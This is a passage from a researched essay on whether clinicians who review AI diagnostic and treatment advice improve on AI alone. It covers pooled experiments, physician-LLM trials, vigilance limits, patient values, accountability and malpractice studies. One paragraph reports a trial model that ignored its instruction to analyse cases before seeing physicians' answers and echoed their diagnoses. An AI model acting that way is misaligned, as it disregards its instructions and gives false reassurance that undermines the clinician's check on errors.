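Both clinicians catch 70 percent of the AI errors they could catch, but the first makes the results worse because she also rejects 40 percent of the good advice. The results would be worse still at the rates Cabitza and colleagues found in their pooled studies. Clinicians who kept five-sixths of their correct answers but accepted only a third of the good advice would catch about 67 errors and overturn about 120 of the AI's correct answers, leaving the clinic with about 847 right.

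For checking to help, the clinician and the AI must also make errors on different patients. If they shared 60 errors instead of 20, they would disagree in 140 cases where the AI is right and 40 where she is. The second clinician would then catch 28 errors and overturn 28 correct answers, so her checking would leave the total number of errors unchanged.

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel argues that the better AI becomes, the more likely a doctor who overrules it is to be making a mistake. Suppose the second clinician reviews a system that is right in 990 cases and whose errors are still independent of the clinician's.

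| | AI right in 900 | AI right in 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where the clinician is right | 80 | 8 |
| Disagreements where the AI is right | 180 | 198 |
| Errors she catches | 56 | 6 |
| Correct answers she overturns | 36 | 40 |
| Right after review | 920 | 956 |

The clinician behaves the same way in both columns, but her review adds 20 right answers with the weaker system and loses 34 with the better one. To improve on the better system alone, she would have to accept more than 97 percent of its correct advice in cases where her own first answer was different.

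So the second premise is a sound warning, but it doesn't hold in every case. Whether a clinician working with AI does worse than AI alone depends on how much more accurate the AI is than the clinician, how much their errors overlap, and how the clinician handles disagreements, all of which a hospital can measure.

A clinician who approves everything catches nothing and overturns nothing (S is zero and R is one), so the results are the same as the AI's alone. Over-reliance therefore makes a check useless, whereas under-reliance can make it harmful, which is why the JAMA argument depends on algorithm aversion. A useless check can still do harm indirectly if a hospital buys a weaker program because it expects its doctors to catch the mistakes.

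### What the pooled experiments found

The second premise is based on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

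| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where humans were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than humans | −0.54 |

The first two rows explain much of the disagreement. People did better with AI than without it, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Supporters of keeping a human in the loop usually cite the comparison with people working without AI. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that this is the relevant comparison for physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised test of it, in which physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations with AI and 65 percent without. Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI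 Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also reported benefits for human-AI teams, usually on short-term measures of a single task.

Comparing assisted with unassisted physicians is the right test if law or ethics rules out using AI alone, but it is incomplete if AI alone is a real option.

One set of experiments in the analysis, by Cabrera and colleagues, gave people the same kind of help with different tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. They were right about the birds 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer.

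A simpler habit, sticking to one's own opinion, could produce part of the same pattern. Suppose people keep five-sixths of their correct answers when the AI disagrees and accept a third of the good advice they get. If the AI is right in 900 cases and they are right in 800, they end up with about 53 fewer correct answers than the AI. If the accuracies are reversed, they lose 30 correct answers and gain about 27, which leaves them only about 3 below their own score alone. The habit does little harm when people are usually right. If it is the cause, clinicians could improve a team's results without becoming better diagnosticians, by giving more weight to advice from a system with a better record.

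The pooled figures are a weak guide to any particular clinic. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, but others tested students or paid online workers. The results also varied enormously, and hardly any of the variation was due to chance. A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues is more relevant because it covered 52 clinical studies. Medical Economics quotes its finding that physicians with AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of physicians or AI working alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Finding no improvement over AI alone is milder than the JAMA claim that hybrids are worse. It undercuts the promise of 980 right answers in 1,000, but gives no reason to think that removing the clinician would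 help patients.

### Physicians with language models

The 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, described earlier, is the most-quoted medical example of AI alone outperforming clinicians who use it. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, compared with 76 percent for physicians who could consult it, perhaps because the physicians had little experience with such models.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers kept the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial but changed the procedure. Seventy US physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the team had instructed to act as a collaborator. It listed its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's, and criticised both lists. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group gave their own answers first and then revised them.

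Physicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they saw it second, compared with 75 percent before seeing it. The paper gives the AI's score alone as 87 percent in its results and 90 percent in its abstract. Neither group differed significantly from the AI, but the AI's score came from only 30 responses, too few to rule out a modest gap. These physicians also had more experience with such models, as only 8 percent were first-time users, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial. With those reservations, a much better procedure seems to have closed most of the gap between hybrids and AI alone that the JAMA article treats as typical, but the physicians still did not measurably improve on the AI's score.

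Seeing the AI's opinion first led clinicians to better final diagnoses and next steps, by about 9 percentage points. Committing to an answer first makes people stick to it, which does more harm when the AI is usually right. When clinicians saw the AI's opinion second, their scores on those parts of the answer rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by one point out of four.

The trial also found that the physician's answers influenced the model's, which counting clinicians' decisions would not have revealed. The model had instructions to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. Its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it was given the physician's answers, compared with 3 percent when it was given only the case. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, and it may reassure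 a physician who is wrong. The software can easily prevent this by withholding the physician's answers until the model has given its own.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, seeing the AI's diagnosis helped clinicians a great deal, but their review improved little, if at all, on the AI alone. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, each time giving a diagnosis before and after they saw the AI's. They corrected 384 of their own errors and introduced 46. They rejected the AI's answer in 104 of 499 disagreements and were right in 33 of those, so they caught 33 AI errors. But in another 33 assessments, they first agreed with the AI on the correct diagnosis and then changed it to a wrong one, which cancelled that gain. They may also have rejected correct advice in some of the other 71 disagreements. At most five of the 384 corrections could have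 been of errors that the clinician had first shared with the AI, so the review improved on the AI alone by at most five assessments in 1,300. It made the results worse if the AI was right in more than five of those 71 disagreements.

### The 461 visits

These studies all used written cases or stored images. For evidence from real patients, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues, in a reply that Wachter (2026) published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. Robert Wachter is a physician whose book on medical AI ranks AI-aided physicians as the highest tier of care and AI alone as "economy class". In Zeltzer's study of 461 visits, an AI program questioned patients by online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the same patients and made their own recommendations, which were worse than the AI's "even though physicians had access to the AI's recommendations".

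The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them. If most never opened them, the study compared AI with physicians working alone and shows nothing about a physician's check. If they read the recommendations and rejected good advice, the study is the best evidence for the JAMA argument. The reply treats this second possibility as established, but its description of the study shows only that the physicians had access. The study also compared recommendations, and every patient saw a physician, so it cannot show how patients would have fared with the AI alone.

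### Objections from real practice

Wachter accepts that physicians may sometimes hinder an AI that starts with a curated set of facts, but he doubts that this holds for patients who arrive without one. A reader replying to Prasad's essay takes this further, arguing that a physician reviewing an AI's answer to a written case has nothing to correct because somebody has already checked the facts. The reader adds that the physician in a clinic may be the only one trying to find out whether the record is true.

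Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that AI can collect the facts too. Physicians judged AMIE's questioning about a patient's complaint favourably in 97 percent of simulated consultations, compared with 50 percent for the human doctors. Those ratings may overstate AMIE's advantage, since it diagnosed about as well from the human doctors' transcripts as from its own conversations. The patients were also played by actors following a script, who know their symptoms better than many real patients do.

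The objection is a good one, but it only supports review by doctors who have evidence that the AI lacks. Doctors get such evidence by examining the patient, like the doctor at the eye clinic who heard about the cricket ball, but not by approving drafts based on the same record that the AI has read. A hospital that wants its reviewers to improve on the AI therefore has to let them see the patient, or at least speak to the patient by telephone.

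A second objection is that the experiments tested people who had no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers that reported the 106 experiments. The typical study gave people one session with no practice and never told them whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Teams with feedback scored slightly above the better partner working alone (g = 0.12) and teams without it slightly below (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

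None of these studies varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The finding is still plausible, because explanations are hard to use until people have learned which ones accompany wrong answers. Clinicians rarely get to learn this in ordinary work, so a fair trial of oversight would train them on past cases with known answers before comparing them with the AI.

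Average accuracy also counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth keeping in fields such as radiology, even if they lower average accuracy, when they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. The first clinician in the table caught 56 errors and overturned 72 correct answers. Her review is still worth having if the errors she catches are, on average, more than about 1.3 times as harmful as those she introduces. That could easily be true at the eye clinic, where a missed disease does far more harm than a needless appointment. The clinic could let her add referrals but not cancel them without a further scan. She then could not introduce the most serious kind of error, but there would be more false alarms.

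This defence depends on clinicians catching the dangerous errors, and so far there is little evidence that they do. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also reply that physicians' own errors kill. They compare keeping a physician in the loop with letting people drive cars that have automatic safety features, and say such cars kill 70 percent more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. But cars can be compared by counting deaths on real roads, while nobody has a comparable count for AI-alone medicine. Emanuel conceded to Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the studies of clinicians working with language models and still called the evidence "preliminary yet highly uncertain". They want trials in ordinary clinics, with safety as the main measure.

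### The limits of vigilance

Someone who monitors a reliable machine has to stay alert for errors that rarely happen. Suppose the eye-screening program is right in 990 of 1,000 cases and a doctor spends one minute on each. She will work for nearly 17 hours to catch, at best, eight of the ten errors, because she can't recognise the other two. For most of that time, agreeing with the program without looking would give the same result as looking carefully. Parasuraman and Riley described how operators stop monitoring automation properly under such conditions.

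Telling clinicians to concentrate harder is unlikely to overcome this. A hospital would also find it hard to notice the problem from its ordinary records. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care encounters in which clinicians could see the AI's list of diagnoses. They chose the top diagnosis in 60.9 percent of encounters and one from anywhere on the list in 84.2 percent. Those figures would look much the same whether the clinicians had weighed every suggestion or picked the most convenient one.

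A hospital could measure how often its doctors catch AI errors by mixing old cases with known errors into the daily queue. Having errors to find might also help the doctors stay alert. The hospital would have to keep the number of planted cases small, because each one takes time from a real patient, and doctors who see too many wrong AI answers may start to reject correct ones.

### Dividing the work

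In over 95 percent of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the AI gave advice and the human made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Those teams did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but with so few experiments the result could easily be chance. Dividing the work is attractive because each case or step goes to whichever of the two does it better, so nobody has to settle a disagreement.

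If the eye clinic follows the earlier rule, sending blurred photographs to the doctor and leaving sharp ones to the program, it still gets 940 of the 1,000 readings right, compared with 900 for the program alone. If 150 photographs are blurred, the doctor reads only those and can spend the rest of the day on patients.

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard made a similar proposal at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, based on a study of radiologists. An AI model ranked chest X-rays more accurately than 78 percent of 227 radiologists, yet its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Help worked best when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, and advice the AI was unsure of made results worse. He suggests that the AI should read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its opinion only when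 they were unsure. These results come from radiology, which the JAMA paper treats as the field where hybrids work best. They suggest that how the work is shared matters more than whether a human takes part.

The Swedish mammography trial divided the work less fully. The program's score decided how many radiologists read each examination, but at least one always did. The trial supports dividing work more strongly than any of the laboratory experiments do, because the investigators followed real women until their next screening was due.

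Work can also be divided by step. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports a medical example in which thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of texts explaining end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. The texts were written by physicians, by AI, or by physicians revising an AI draft. An estimated 85 percent of the revised drafts earned one of the top ratings, compared with 65 percent of the physicians' own texts and 53 percent of the AI's. A reviser can keep the good paragraphs and fix the bad one, whereas a doctor checking a diagnosis has to accept or reject all of it. The study used written scenarios from one hospital, though, and did not measure how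 families would receive the explanations.

The weak point of any division is the rule that assigns the cases. In the eye clinic's scheme, nobody looks at the sharp photographs, including the 30 where the doctor would have been right and the program is wrong. A program may also be confident and mistaken, or a new camera may change which photographs it tends to misread. The clinic could detect such problems by having eye specialists check a random sample of sharp photographs. If the program normally errs on one sharp photograph in 20, a sample of 50 a week should contain about 30 errors after 12 weeks, and about 60 if the error rate has doubled. The clinic would then learn that its rule had stopped working, although nearly all the individual mistakes would fall outside the sample and go uncaught.

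## Judgement and accountability: what should stay with the clinician

If the eye clinic's program never made a mistake, a doctor who changed its results could only make them worse, so accuracy would give no reason for human review. Many physicians would still want a clinician involved. They argue that choosing a treatment depends on the patient's values as well as the facts, that somebody must answer for the choice, and that care includes a human relationship.

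These reasons for keeping a human involved could hold even if the system were always right, but they don't show that the human has to be a physician. The patient might tell a software program what he values, a hospital might be accountable for the choice, and a nurse might provide the relationship.

### Values in the choice of treatment

The ethicist Rosalind McDougall made a well-known version of the argument from values in 2019, using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. Any ranking of treatments depends on a goal, such as a longer life, which the patient may not share. McDougall warned that if the goal is fixed and hidden, medicine could move back towards paternalism, with the software's makers deciding what is good for the patient.

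Take a woman and a man of 76 who have the same cancer and are equally fit. A system predicts, correctly, what each treatment would do for either of them:

| | Strong treatment | Mild treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Months of life | 24 | 18 |
| Months feeling ill | 12 | 3 |
| Months feeling fairly well | 12 | 15 |

Let w be the value a patient puts on a month of illness, as a fraction of the value of a month of feeling well. The strong treatment is then worth 12 + 12w and the mild one 15 + 3w, so the strong one is better for anyone whose w is above one third. The woman wants as much time with her grandchildren as she can get, even from her bed. Her w is 0.8, so the strong treatment is worth 21.6 to her and the mild one 17.4. The man lives alone and dreads being ill. His w is 0.1, so the strong treatment is worth 13.2 to him and the mild one 15.3, and he should choose the mild one.

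A system that ranks treatments by survival would recommend the strong treatment to both patients. This would be bad advice for the man, even if all the system's predictions were correct. Using an average w of 0.5 for every patient would not help him, because the strong treatment would still score higher, 18 to 16.5. More data about the cancer won't fix this either, because w depends on the man.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, follow the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino in separating three questions a clinician has to answer: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They accept that AI can help with treatment options, and even that refusing a tool known to reduce errors would need a justification. But they hold that deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom, which AI lacks. Rozek (2026),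 in *As I See It*, reports that Virginia Sun of Harvard Medical School believes AI can't discern whether a patient prefers longevity or quality of life, or surgery or radiation.

One reply is that AI can ask patients about their values. A language model could describe both treatments to the man and ask how he feels about months of illness. It would only need to learn whether his w was above or below a third. McDougall wanted "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals. Doctors also have to ask to learn a patient's values, and a busy doctor may not do so.

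This reply defeats Sun's claim as it stands, but asking is harder than it sounds. Many people have no settled answer when first asked, and the answer they give may depend on the wording. The strong treatment can accurately be described as giving the man six more months of life or nine more months of illness. The formula also leaves things out. If his daughter is getting married in 20 months, he may want the strong treatment after all. Someone also has to notice if he is refusing it because he is depressed, or because his son is answering for him.

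Clinicians can get all of this wrong too, and they may steer patients towards what they would choose themselves. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a doctor or a language model is better at helping people work out what they want. They could assign patients to talk to one or the other, and check months later whether the patients understood the choice and still stood by it. The argument from values does establish that the patient's own priorities must be able to change the recommendation. But it gives the clinician a lasting role only if she is better than the software at finding out what those priorities are.

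### Parsons and Rodman's argument

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both physicians, give the clinician a different role. They set it out in the Annals of Internal Medicine in 2026, and UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes the main passages. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records. The clinician's enduring role, in their view, is accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

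1. Deciding how to treat a patient means choosing which risks that patient should accept, and no general answer is correct for everyone.
2. Good care therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and someone must answer for the departure.
3. A person truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in its outcome.
4. AI has nothing to lose, however accurate it becomes.
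5. Therefore, the clinician must go on owning these decisions.

If the system recommends the strong treatment for the man with cancer because it extends life, a clinician who gives him the mild one is right to depart from the recommendation. Parsons and Rodman point out that such cases are common, because patients often have several illnesses at once, or goals that differ from what the trials measured.

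The conclusion needs more support. If AI can't own a decision because it has nothing to lose, the clinician could own it, but so could the hospital that bought the system or the company that built it. Parsons and Rodman also need a reason to think that a clinician's stake is good for patients.

### Whether a stake improves decisions

Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That is very plausible, but it doesn't mean the clinician weighs them better.

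Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* reports an online experiment that ended in January 2026. Ninety-six licensed physicians each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24, which differed only in what they read about responsibility.

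| What the physicians read | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made a difference of about one diagnosis in 240. Liu and Wu conclude that liability pressure may not be enough to overcome errors of judgement. The well-timed reminder had a much larger effect. The physicians who received it and the shared-responsibility group did not differ significantly in how often they changed their answers, so the reminder probably did more than make people switch.

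One comparison supports Parsons and Rodman. Physicians with full responsibility scored ten points higher than those who shared it, which fits the idea that people take less care when blame is divided. But the result was barely significant, and the groups were small. The physicians also had no real stake, since they could not be sued and would never meet the patients. The experiment shows that a statement about responsibility does little by itself, which is useful to know because hospitals often issue such statements. It is much weaker evidence about how responsibility affects a doctor who will see the same patient again next month.

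Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who expects to see a patient again considers which choices will preserve the relationship if things go badly. This could make her more careful and more honest. It could also tempt her to avoid a conversation that the patient needs but won't welcome.

### Who else could answer

Suppose the eye-screening program clears a woman who has the disease, and she loses sight in one eye. She may want an explanation, compensation, assurance that the fault has been fixed, and perhaps a penalty for anyone who was careless. The clinic and the manufacturer are better placed than the doctor to provide nearly all of this, because they chose the program, set its threshold and can change it. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, also wants developers to be accountable for how their models perform.

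The man with cancer is a different case. When he dies after 18 months, his family may ask why he didn't have the treatment that would have given him 24. The hospital can produce a record of his decision, but a good answer has to come from someone who discussed it with him and judged that he meant it. Parsons and Rodman's argument is therefore much stronger for choices like his than for reading photographs. They apply it to such choices themselves, since they expect AI to take on more of diagnosis.

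A company's stake is mostly financial, so it may pay occasional claims if that is cheaper than fixing a faulty program. That is a reason to increase the penalties or hold a named person in the company responsible, but not much of a reason to hold the doctor responsible for a fault she couldn't have found.

### A signature without control

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Omeljančiuk and colleagues think clinical AI creates one. If a clinician relies on an opaque algorithm she can't verify, it is unclear whether she or its developers should answer for the result.

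Clinicians tend to expect to be held responsible if a patient is harmed after they rely on AI. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, held interviews and focus groups with 40 staff in one English hospital trust. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for patient outcomes, but they also relied on AI's output and wondered who would be liable if it malfunctioned. A psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had no doubt that if a psychiatrist trusts the machine and the patient dies by suicide, "it's still the psychiatrist's fault".

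A hospital can appear to close the gap by having a doctor sign every result. Suppose the eye clinic gives her two hours to approve 600 photographs that the program has cleared, or 12 seconds for each. Her signature identifies her as the person to sue, but she has decided almost nothing. By Parsons and Rodman's test, she doesn't own these decisions, because she has no time to reason about them. The bioethicist John Lantos, in *The Lost Aura of the Doctor in the Age of AI*, fears that this will become normal, with doctors "retaining responsibility while ceding autonomy".

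Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose "meaningful human control" as the remedy. They want clinical judgement to come first, with no forced automation. They also want systems that people can trace and explain, openness with patients, and clinicians who keep the authority to decide. The doctor with 12 seconds per photograph could formally have that authority, but she would also need the time to use it and some protection from managers who count her overrides against her.

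Even with more time, she may do best to follow the program without working through each photograph if it is clearly more accurate than she is. Then she isn't reasoning about the decision, however much control she has. Parsons and Rodman can accept this for diagnosis because they see the clinician's role as choosing what to do next. But AI now advises on that too. On the written management cases described earlier, o1-preview did far better than physicians using conventional resources. If such results hold up with real patients, clinicians may come to follow AI on many routine treatment decisions as well. They would then decide for themselves only when the patient's wishes or circumstances call for a different treatment.

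### How malpractice law treats following and overriding AI

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. In cases involving AI, the breach is usually the difficult part. Courts used to ask mainly whether the physician had followed customary practice, but they now ask more flexibly what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges appoint independent experts, whose opinion is often decisive.

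Price and colleagues had suggested that the law would discourage physicians from following AI when it recommends something unusual, because standard care is the safer choice in court. Tacconelli and colleagues tested this with an invented patient, Ella, who has ovarian cancer and comes to harm after chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants imagined that they were deciding the lawsuit and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. Here are the average ratings, arranged by the dose Ella received:

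| Who rated the decision | Dose given | Physician followed the AI | Physician overrode the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (1,202) | Standard | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| US adults | Nonstandard | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| German physicians (248) | Standard | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| German adults (1,358) | Standard | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| German adults | Nonstandard | 4.8 | 4.7 |

For the same dose, physicians who had followed the AI were always judged more reasonable than those who had not, though two of the six differences could easily be due to chance, the one among German physicians for the standard dose and the one among German adults for the nonstandard dose. According to the American result, a physician who gives standard care against the AI's advice loses some of the protection that standard care would normally give her. Physicians were judged about equally reasonable whether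 they accepted or rejected a nonstandard recommendation, so fear of a lawsuit gives them little reason to reject one, contrary to what Price and colleagues expected.

However, the differences are small, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale. In addition, participants rated how reasonable the decision was rather than returning a verdict.

Studies of radiologists did ask for something closer to a verdict, and found larger effects. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the two groups as 652 and 682 people. These are the results for the brain bleed:

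| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of a program's "clear" results that are wrong. In the first example, the eye-screening program cleared 820 people, 10 of whom had the disease, so its rate was 1.2 percent. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and that they are kinder to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

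Agreeing with the AI did not fully protect the clinician, since half the participants sided with the patient when both had missed the bleed. When the clinician overrode a correct flag, that share was about 25 percentage points higher.

The same group then varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. According to AJMC (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleed worse. Nearly 75 percent of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 percent when he had read it once without the AI and again with it.

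The double reading therefore brought the radiologist back to about where he would have been without AI. But it takes longer and might not help patients. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better on final diagnoses when they saw the AI's opinion first. The task was different, but a hospital could find that the legally safest procedure is not the most accurate one.

The researchers used only invented cases because most real claims settle out of court or take years. The participants did not hear witnesses or deliberate as a jury would. The percentages are a poor guide to a radiologist's actual risk, but the penalty for overriding a correct flag is large enough to take seriously.

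It also bears on whether having a personal stake improves decisions. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 12 of the AI's flags and is right about 11 of them. If she fears a lawsuit, she will order further tests for all 12. That may be the right policy when the flag is for a brain bleed and the test is another scan, because it finds the bleed she would have missed. It may do more harm than good when the test is a risky biopsy. Fear of being sued pushes her towards the tests in both situations. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety, discomfort and higher bills.

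*Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* suggests that AI may become part of the legal standard of care. If that happens, a physician who did not consult it might have to explain why.

### Whether it is fair to blame the reviewer

Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law, has argued that it is unfair to leave a physician "holding the bag" when a system goes wrong after the physician has learned to trust it because it was right the last 20 times. Robert Wachter recounts her objection in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026).

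Physicians rely on other people and machines all the time. A doctor who acts sensibly on a laboratory's blood test has not been careless if the laboratory mixed up the samples, and nobody expects her to repeat the test herself. A clinician who reviews an AI system's output is in a worse position if her job is defined as catching its errors and the work makes that close to impossible. This is so even if, as a defender of the present arrangement could say, physicians accept the responsibility knowingly and are well paid for it.

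It seems fair to blame a clinician for a mistake she had a realistic chance of avoiding. If the patient with the flagged photograph told her about the cricket ball and she ignored it, she should answer for that. But the clinic should answer for mistakes she made while approving the program's 600 photographs at 12 seconds each, because it set the pace and took the savings. The law could make hospitals liable for errors that their reviewers had no reasonable way to catch, which would give hospitals a reason to find out whether their reviewers catch errors.

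### The doorman and the relationship

Wachter's own case for keeping physicians compares them to doormen. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* summarises the analogy, which he used against the JAMA article by Emanuel and his co-authors. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work. But doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them. A building that loses its doorman therefore loses more than someone to open doors. Similarly, anyone who thinks a physician's job is only diagnosis and choosing treatments will overlook work such as breaking bad news or guiding someone towards the right choice.

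In the reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the analogy wonderful but inapplicable, because keeping doormen doesn't cause deaths. They write that physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that 15 to 35 percent of older people living outside institutions are prescribed drugs that the American Geriatrics Society lists as inappropriate for their age. They ask whether what only physicians can do outweighs the accuracy lost by keeping them involved.

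That would be the right question if physicians had to make the decisions in order to do their other work, but they don't. The reply is about the harm done by their decisions, and the doorman analogy is about the other work. A hospital could let AI settle the diagnosis and have a doctor explain it, answer questions and discuss what to do, without giving her the power to overrule it. The figures also describe how often physicians err, mostly without AI. To count the deaths caused by keeping physicians involved, one would have to know how many of these errors AI alone would have avoided and how many new ones it would have made.

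Most buildings do without a doorman, and the rest charge residents for one, a weakness in the analogy that its critics don't mention. If physicians' other work is like a doorman's, hospitals may offer it only to patients who can pay.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, doubts that the relationship has to be with a physician. He guesses that an oncologist spends 5 percent of the week on long conversations about the end of life. A palliative care doctor, an oncology nurse or even a medical student could comfort the patient instead. He imagines the JAMA authors would prefer AI and a local nurse, chosen for her bedside manner, who visits the patient at home. Many patients might well prefer that to a waiting room. The proposal works less well when comfort and medical judgement are hard to separate. A man deciding whether to stop chemotherapy wants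 kindness, but he also wants to know what the next month will be like, and the nurse would need to know the answer or have the AI at hand.

Others doubt that the doctor-patient relationship needs a human doctor. Lantos writes that his doctors were excellent when he was a patient, but that chatbots were better at helping him understand what was going on. He wonders whether physicians will become technicians while AI does the explaining. Wachter himself, in KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026), discusses why the relationship may be easier to replace than physicians believe.

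Omeljančiuk and colleagues would reply that understanding is not enough, because an algorithm can process signs of suffering but can't respond to suffering as a human being does. A patient who has only the algorithm has nobody to confide in. Whether this matters depends on what the patient wants. Someone who wants a clear explanation of his blood results may not care whether the explainer feels anything, but someone who has just learned that he is dying may care a great deal, even if the chatbot would have chosen better words. Kao (2025), in *What Makes a Good Physician?*, writes that patients expect both skilled judgement and compassion from their physicians. Patients have had to get both from the same person because no one else had the skill, but they may choose differently if AI supplies more of that skill.

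### What the professional bodies say

In August 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework on the physician's role, written with the Digital Medicine Society. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* lists the framework's five enduring responsibilities: to preserve trust through human connection, exercise clinical judgement, lead changes in medical practice, oversee the responsible use of technology, and advance the profession. The two organisations wrote that they do not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) reports that an accompanying roadmap sets goals for physicians, other clinicians, patients, policymakers and insurers.

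John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. That is a fair objection to reducing medicine to five cognitive tasks, but diagnostic accuracy still matters because a missed cancer can harm the patient.

In an older paper, published in June 2024, the ACP recommends that AI should "complement and not supplant" the reasoning and decisions of clinicians (reproduced in Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita, 2024, *Annals On Call*). The college prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for this reason. It also wants patients to know, where possible, when AI is likely to be involved in their care. Its board approved the paper in February 2024, before most of the comparisons between language models and physicians described earlier, and the college wrote in it that it was too early to comment on the full scope of generative AI.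 The paper is therefore weak evidence of what the college would conclude from the newer results.

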